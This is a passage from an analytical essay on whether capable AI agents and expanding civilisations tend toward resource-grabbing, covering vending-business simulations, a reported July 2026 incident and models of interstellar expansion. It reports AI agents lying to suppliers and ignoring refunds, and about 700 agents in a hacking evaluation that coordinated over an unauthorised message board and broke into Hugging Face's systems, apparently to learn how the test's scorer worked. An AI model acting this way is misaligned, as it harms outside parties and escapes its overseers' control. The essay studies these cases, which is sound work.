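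Most of this conduct looks like the narrow pursuit of the assigned task, which was to make money. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies comes closest to what Bostrom predicts, because power over someone else was a means to an end. Imitation could also explain it. Stories and business writing contain plenty of price wars, bluffs and attempts to corner a market, and a model that learned from them might reproduce such tactics whenever it runs a company.

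The results don't show models becoming steadily more extractive as they improve. Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before it, but Fable 5, which Andon Labs reported on 12 days later, behaved worse. This suggests that details of training make a large difference. Less reassuringly, the model that set the profit record lied and ignored refunds, and a company choosing a system by its profits might well choose that one.

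### How much the test decides

Agents running real shops have behaved quite differently, though they were older models. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic said it came close to success but failed in curious ways. Futurism also describes a trial at a newspaper's offices, where an AI shopkeeper with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which an extractive maximiser would be unlikely to do, and ruined the business.

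Real shops also limit what an agent can get away with. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had installed seven real machines in offices. Their agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but customers could message them, and the agents could pay Andon Labs to do physical jobs such as restocking. An agent that cheats there has to keep dealing with the people it cheated. Comparing these shops with the simulations can't isolate the cause of any difference in behaviour, because the models, instructions and customers all changed together.

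Instructions can also change what a result means. The original GovSim's instructions were neutral, but in a version described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), each agent is told to maximise its long-run harvest, and the agents can't talk to each other. If they empty the lake, that is weak evidence about whether models are greedy when left to themselves, because the researchers gave them the goal, and better evidence about whether they can pursue it.

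Better tests would keep the model and the simulation the same and change one instruction at a time. Suppose a vending agent lies to suppliers when told to earn as much as possible, but not when told to run an honest business. The lying would look like obedience to the first instruction. If the agent lied in both cases, even when lying lost it money, a habit from training would be more likely. To test for resource-seeking, researchers could tell the agent that it needs only $5,000 and that anything more has no value. If it kept cheating suppliers after reaching $5,000, that would be much stronger evidence of resource-seeking than any high score.

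A model might also treat a simulation as a game. People who would never cheat a shopkeeper will bluff at poker, and a model that recognises that a supplier is imaginary may likewise treat lying to it as harmless. TechRepublic makes the related point that Opus 5's results don't prove it would act the same way in a live business. But a model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation could still do harm if it mistook a real situation for one.

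### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, AI agents did real damage outside a test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

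If METR is right, the agents were narrowly pursuing a task. They broke into another company's computers to get information about a score, and they didn't need a drive to survive or a desire for money to do it. Their modest goal didn't limit the means they used, just as the guardian of a lake might decide to buy the town. The incident is better evidence for Bostrom's argument than any of the games, because the agents took something from an outsider without being told to, apparently to help with their task.

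The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence that most AI systems would do the same. The test was about hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways into computers, and an agent with an accounting task might never have thought of breaking in. About 500 of the agents didn't join in. The 700 that did could read one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. This also made the attack worse for Hugging Face, because one agent's idea could easily spread to hundreds of others.

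## Could a few expansionist agents overrun the rest?

About 500 of the agents in OpenAI's hacking test didn't join the attack on Hugging Face, but that didn't protect the company. Similarly, even if most capable agents are content with what they have, one lineage that keeps expanding and copying itself could end up holding nearly everything.

Suppose such a lineage starts with a millionth of what everyone else holds and doubles its holdings every year. If the others stand still, it catches up with them in 20 years. If they double their holdings every two years, it needs 40 years, and if they double theirs every year, it never gains on them. Whether a few outliers can take over depends on how the others respond and on whether there is anything left to expand into. Space has plenty of room and no owners, so writers have developed the objection in most detail for civilisations that settle other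 stars.

### A race for empty stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who land at a star, build up a colony and then launch more ships. He assumed that colonies act independently, that their values vary or can change, and that an unclaimed star goes to whoever arrives first. He doubted that anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. In his model, after enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose way of life keeps them there.

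Suppose each flight covers 10 light years and takes 100 years. One group launches new ships 100 years after landing, while another first spends 900 years building a good society. The first group advances 10 light years every 200 years, and the second does so every 1,000 years. After 100,000 years, the first has travelled 5,000 light years and the second 1,000. People in the second group may live better, but by the time they are ready to move on, the first group will have taken the next stars.

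Life at Hanson's frontier is extremely wasteful. On average, only one of the ships a colony launches survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could accept slower growth in numbers in return for more speed, and they would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Selection for speed produces this outcome whatever the colonists' motives are.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists take whatever supports rapid growth. They leave most starlight unused, because the huge structures needed to collect it would take too long to contribute to that growth. So even these colonists, which maximise speed, don't use everything they can reach.

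### Grabby civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues tried to estimate how common expansionist civilisations are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

Hanson and colleagues' evidence is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If life has to pass through *n* very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time *t* rises in proportion to *t*^*n*. Their middle estimate for *n* is 6, so doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after us unless something prevents it. They suggest that grabby civilisations will prevent it by soon filling the universe, leaving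 no empty space for latecomers to evolve in. Others have proposed that planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for life, but this would explain why we seem early only if it ruled out nearly all such planets.

We don't see any grabby civilisations, and Hanson and colleagues infer from this that such civilisations expand very fast. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships about 110 million years later. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the ships would arrive nine billion years after the light, so we would be much more likely to live at a time when we could see them coming.

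With these assumptions, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

These estimates are compatible with nearly every civilisation being restrained. We would expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there were more than 10,000 non-grabby civilisations for every grabby one. At that ratio, 99.99 per cent of civilisations would stay small, and the rest would still take nearly all the available space.

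The model assumes that some civilisations become grabby. Hanson and colleagues support this by pointing out that species and cultures on Earth have tended to spread into new territory when they could, but they admit that the chance of any one civilisation becoming grabby may be tiny. A silent sky can't settle whether any civilisation is expanding. Sebastian considers the silence consistent with restraint, though he ranks this as the weakest of his claims. It is also consistent with nobody being out there, with expansion too fast to see coming, and with expansion that hardly changes how galaxies look. If expansion is quiet, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes, failing to see a frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

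### What being slower costs

Restraint is most costly when it slows an agent down in a race that only the fastest can win. Suppose two lineages set out at the same moment and the slower one heads directly away from the faster. If they start a distance *D* apart and the slower one travels at a fraction *k* of its rival's speed, it covers

*Dk*/(1 − *k*)

before the rival overtakes it. The table gives this distance for two civilisations that begin in distant galaxies and for two colonies of the same civilisation that begin at neighbouring stars, again ignoring the expansion of the universe.

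| Speed of the slower lineage, compared with its rival | Start 100 million light years apart | Start 10 light years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 9.9 billion light years | 990 light years |
| 90 per cent | 900 million light years | 90 light years |
| 50 per cent | 100 million light years | 10 light years |
| 10 per cent | 11 million light years | 1 light year |

A restrained civilisation that is only slightly slower than a distant rival can still settle an enormous region. Nothing can travel faster than light, so a civilisation that reaches 99 per cent of that speed never falls far behind anyone. Its own colonies are a greater danger, because one that becomes a little faster or less scrupulous than its neighbours can soon cut them off from the stars ahead.

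Slower lineages might also live on what faster ones leave behind. Hanson considers a second wave of settlers who use resources that grow too slowly to interest the first. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half as much volume, because volume scales with the cube of speed and 0.79³ is about 0.49.

### Can gentle agents copy ruthless ones?

Being gentle need not make an agent slower. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano supposes that people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with different goals controls the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each group could copy, or "steal", whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence. Another AI researcher, Jessica Taylor, had argued that by symmetry all 100 players should then expect equal shares of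 the future, which leaves people with 99 per cent of it.

The groups gain flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which they can later spend on whatever they value. If people spend half of their resources on themselves today and invest the rest, while the AI invests everything, the AI's share rises from 1 per cent to about 2. It stays there if people then save at the same rate as the AI, but keeps rising if they go on spending while the AI saves.

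*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists reasons why the symmetry may not hold. Developers may find it easier to build AI systems for goals that are easy to check, such as higher profits, than for goals like a good education. Simple goals are also easier to coordinate around. Some human values require people to stay alive to decide what they want, and keeping them alive may be a burden that an AI with other goals doesn't have. Taylor's argument also treats the future as a fixed total to divide, but an agent that doesn't care about a forest can threaten to burn it unless those who do care hand over their land.

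People may also copy a strategy badly. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than an agent that plans without them. Christiano worries that people will hand their resources to an AI whose goals differ from theirs because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

Even successful copying could make gentle agents extractive. A gentle group can copy a rival that grows by investing well without hurting anyone, but copying one that grows by seizing farms means seizing farms too. The 99 groups could avoid this by agreeing to punish theft, which might also make it unprofitable for the rival. If theft is still profitable, a group that refuses to steal is no longer matching the rival's strategy, so it can't rely on symmetry for an equal share.

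A group racing to settle empty stars could be extractive without robbing anyone, because burning a planet's fuel to launch ships depletes a finite stock. How much it would have to burn is uncertain. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to favour those who spend more on settlement. Longer flights would mean fewer generations and perhaps different selection pressures. *Relativistic Colonization*, an online post, reports an argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then copy itself and settle the stars there. If so, a gentle civilisation could expand as fast as a ruthless one and still have most of its resources left for other purposes.

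Copying the expansionists also requires a gentle group to put off what it cares about. While it expands, a group that plans to restore forests afterwards looks the same as one that never will. Over thousands of generations, the colonies that come to value expansion for its own sake may send out the most ships, and the plan to restore forests could disappear. AI lineages might keep their aims better than human ones, because software can check its copies for errors. The race would end once no unclaimed galaxies were within anyone's reach, and the group could then restore forests if it still wanted to.

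### Sebastian's filter

Sebastian argues that expansionist lineages would destroy themselves before they could take over. He ranks this as the strongest of his six main claims. In his view, the burdens of expansion grow faster than a civilisation's reach, so only homeostatic civilisations, which keep their needs near set levels, can last.

He illustrates this with a simulation in which each civilisation inherits a tendency to spend surplus resources on expansion and another, which he calls coupling, to invest in its local surroundings. He ran each of 625 combinations of the two traits 20 times. Civilisations with high expansion and low coupling lasted 204 million years on average, and those with low expansion and high coupling lasted 923 million. The second group was reaching the simulation's time limit, so the ratio of 4.5 depends partly on where he set that limit.

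Sebastian also tested whether a lineage could escape rising resource demands by splitting up. Whenever a civilisation's reach passed a threshold, it divided in two and gave half of its resources to a daughter civilisation that started with no reach of its own. In one experiment that began with 200 expansionist civilisations, all the lineages died out after about 550 million years without splitting. With splitting, the population rose to 10,000 before dying out after 1,200 to 1,400 million years. In another experiment that began with a mixture of traits, almost all the survivors were civilisations that expanded little.

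Sebastian concedes that the simulation doesn't test his theory, because he chose the costs himself and, he says, the outcome follows directly from them. He also concedes that fragments might escape if infrastructure inherited from their parents let them expand with fewer resources. He leaves this possibility open, although he thinks such an arrangement would be hard to achieve. But ordinary colonists already inherit something like it. A daughter colony can take its parent's ship designs, star maps and factory plans with it, and copying them takes very few resources.

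His equation shows how much the result depends on the costs he chose. Ignoring random shocks, a civilisation's resources *R* change at the rate

*gR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *αeRL*²/*τ*

where *g* is the fastest rate of regrowth, *K* is the most resources it can hold, *e* is its tendency to expand and *L* is its accumulated reach. The numbers *α* and *τ* set the size of the cost. Suppose resources can regrow by at most 5 per cent per period and expansion uses up 0.05 per cent multiplied by *L*². When *L* reaches 10, the cost is 5 per cent, and from then on the civilisation shrinks. Since reach only accumulates unless the civilisation splits, every civilisation that expands at all will eventually get there. Settling new stars doesn't raise *K* either, so an empire with a thousand stars can hold no more than a village that stayed at home.

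Even with these disadvantages, 204 million years may be plenty of time to cross the galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. Settlers advancing at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross it in ten million years, so the average expansionist lineage could cross it 20 times before dying out. It would fail to cross only if it averaged less than about 0.05 per cent of the speed of light.

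### Does physics make expansion so expensive?

Sebastian takes the *L*² in his cost term from a 2022 paper on the physics of computing. In an early version of that paper, *Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing* (2018), Boyd, Patra and colleagues study the energy needed to erase information quickly. Their main example is a single particle that can sit in either of two wells, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Forcing the particle into one well erases the bit. Doing this infinitely slowly would use the least possible energy. Doing it faster wastes energy in proportion to the speed and to the square of the memory's length, which they measure by how widely the particle's possible positions are spread.

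The length in the paper is therefore the size of a memory device, but Sebastian uses the size of a whole civilisation. Doubling the width of a memory quadruples the energy it wastes, while doubling the number of memories in a civilisation only doubles the waste, whether they are in one room or around different stars. His formula would apply to a civilisation that stored a bit by pushing one particle across the galaxy, but nobody would build a memory like that.

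The power needed to communicate can rise with the square of distance. With the same beam and receiver, reaching twice as far takes about four times the power. But a relay halfway cuts the total in half, because each shorter link needs only a quarter of the power of the long one. With relays at regular intervals, the total power rises only in proportion to distance. Colonies that don't communicate with one another don't need this power.

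Sebastian calculates that coordinating a whole galaxy would continuously use the output of many stars. But the Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, so even the output of a million of them would be only a hundred-thousandth of the total.

He has a better argument about delay. A civilisation can't respond to an event in time if the news and the reply take too long to travel. If it has to respond within a day, it can coordinate only across half a light day, about 87 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To coordinate with the nearest star, it would need to be able to wait more than eight years. These delays are a real obstacle to a central government of the galaxy.

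Hanson's 1998 model assumes that colonies act independently, so it doesn't require a central government. Hanson and colleagues argue that slow communication makes large-scale coordination difficult, which makes it more likely that many local decisions will add up to steady expansion. Sebastian concedes that communication delay doesn't limit uncoordinated replication, but says that each independent fragment would face the same limit and probably become homeostatic. Even if each fragment did, the lineage could still expand, just as rabbits spread across Australia although each rabbit keeps its body temperature near a set level.

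Sebastian also draws on a 2022 theory by Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett. As he describes it, civilisations whose costs grow faster than their size must either burn out or begin to regulate themselves. In a 2024 reply, Jackson and Criado-Perez objected that the theory relies on growth laws established for cities, which may not hold for civilisations. They suggested that diversity, expertise in government and accumulated research could prevent burnout. Sebastian accepts the criticism and says he needs only the general pattern that costs rise faster than benefits as a system grows. But that pattern limits the size of each system, not the number of systems. For example, if a city becomes too expensive to run above ten million people, its residents can build another one.

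### Is one safe design enough?

The outlier objection also limits Drexler's argument in *The Resource Frame* that a few safe designs are enough to refute his opponents. People who worry about outliers accept that many safe designs may exist but fear that somebody will build an unsafe one.

Suppose 20 developers each build a very powerful system, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of making it safe. The chance that all 20 systems are safe is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 64 per cent, even though an average of 19 of the 20 systems would be safe.

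Whether one unsafe system can overrun the rest depends on what the safe systems can do to stop it. Drexler expects highly capable systems that people can steer to help with AI safety, for example by finding security flaws before an attacker does. If 19 systems of similar strength are guarding the computers that the twentieth needs, it may fail to get them. On Earth, an expansionist AI would usually have to take resources from owners who can fight back, whereas Hanson's colonists can claim empty stars. The unsafe system is much more dangerous if it comes first, attacks in a way that is hard to defend against, or can copy itself faster than the others can react.

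To answer the objection that a few expansionist agents could overrun the rest, Drexler would have to show that nearly everyone will choose a safe design, or that those who do can contain those who don't.

### Stopping the outliers

Restrained agents could protect themselves by preventing anyone from expanding without permission. Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Wei Dai mentions two ways to stop dangerous AI systems from arising if copying their strategies won't work. Somebody could gain a large enough advantage to take over the world, or governments could coordinate.

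Expansionist agents would probably have to be stopped before their first ships leave. Suppose a ship departs at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and a patrol sets out ten years later at 95 per cent. The patrol needs 180 years to catch up, and by then both have travelled 171 light years. The ship could have founded colonies on the way. An authority that wanted to police distant stars would have to station patrols there before any settlers arrived, so it would have to expand first. It could still leave the planets as it found them, but only if the patrols stayed loyal for thousands of years without close supervision.

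A single authority that could stop every outlier could also stop everyone else from doing anything it disliked. If it had the wrong goals, or if someone seized control of it, no outside power could correct it. Rivals might also race to become that authority. Each might reasonably fear what the others would do with that much power, and skip safety checks to get there first.

A coalition spreads power more widely, and its members can watch one another and outvote one that goes wrong. But each member gains if it expands in secret while the others restrain themselves, so the coalition needs inspections and penalties, as the lasting commons did. Inspecting software agents is harder than inspecting herds, because copies of an agent are easier to hide than cows. Like the farmers of Törbel, a coalition of AI systems might also protect only its own members, and it might take whatever it wanted from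 people.

If defence were much easier than attack, nobody would need to control everything. Each restrained agent could keep its own territory, however small a share of the universe that became.
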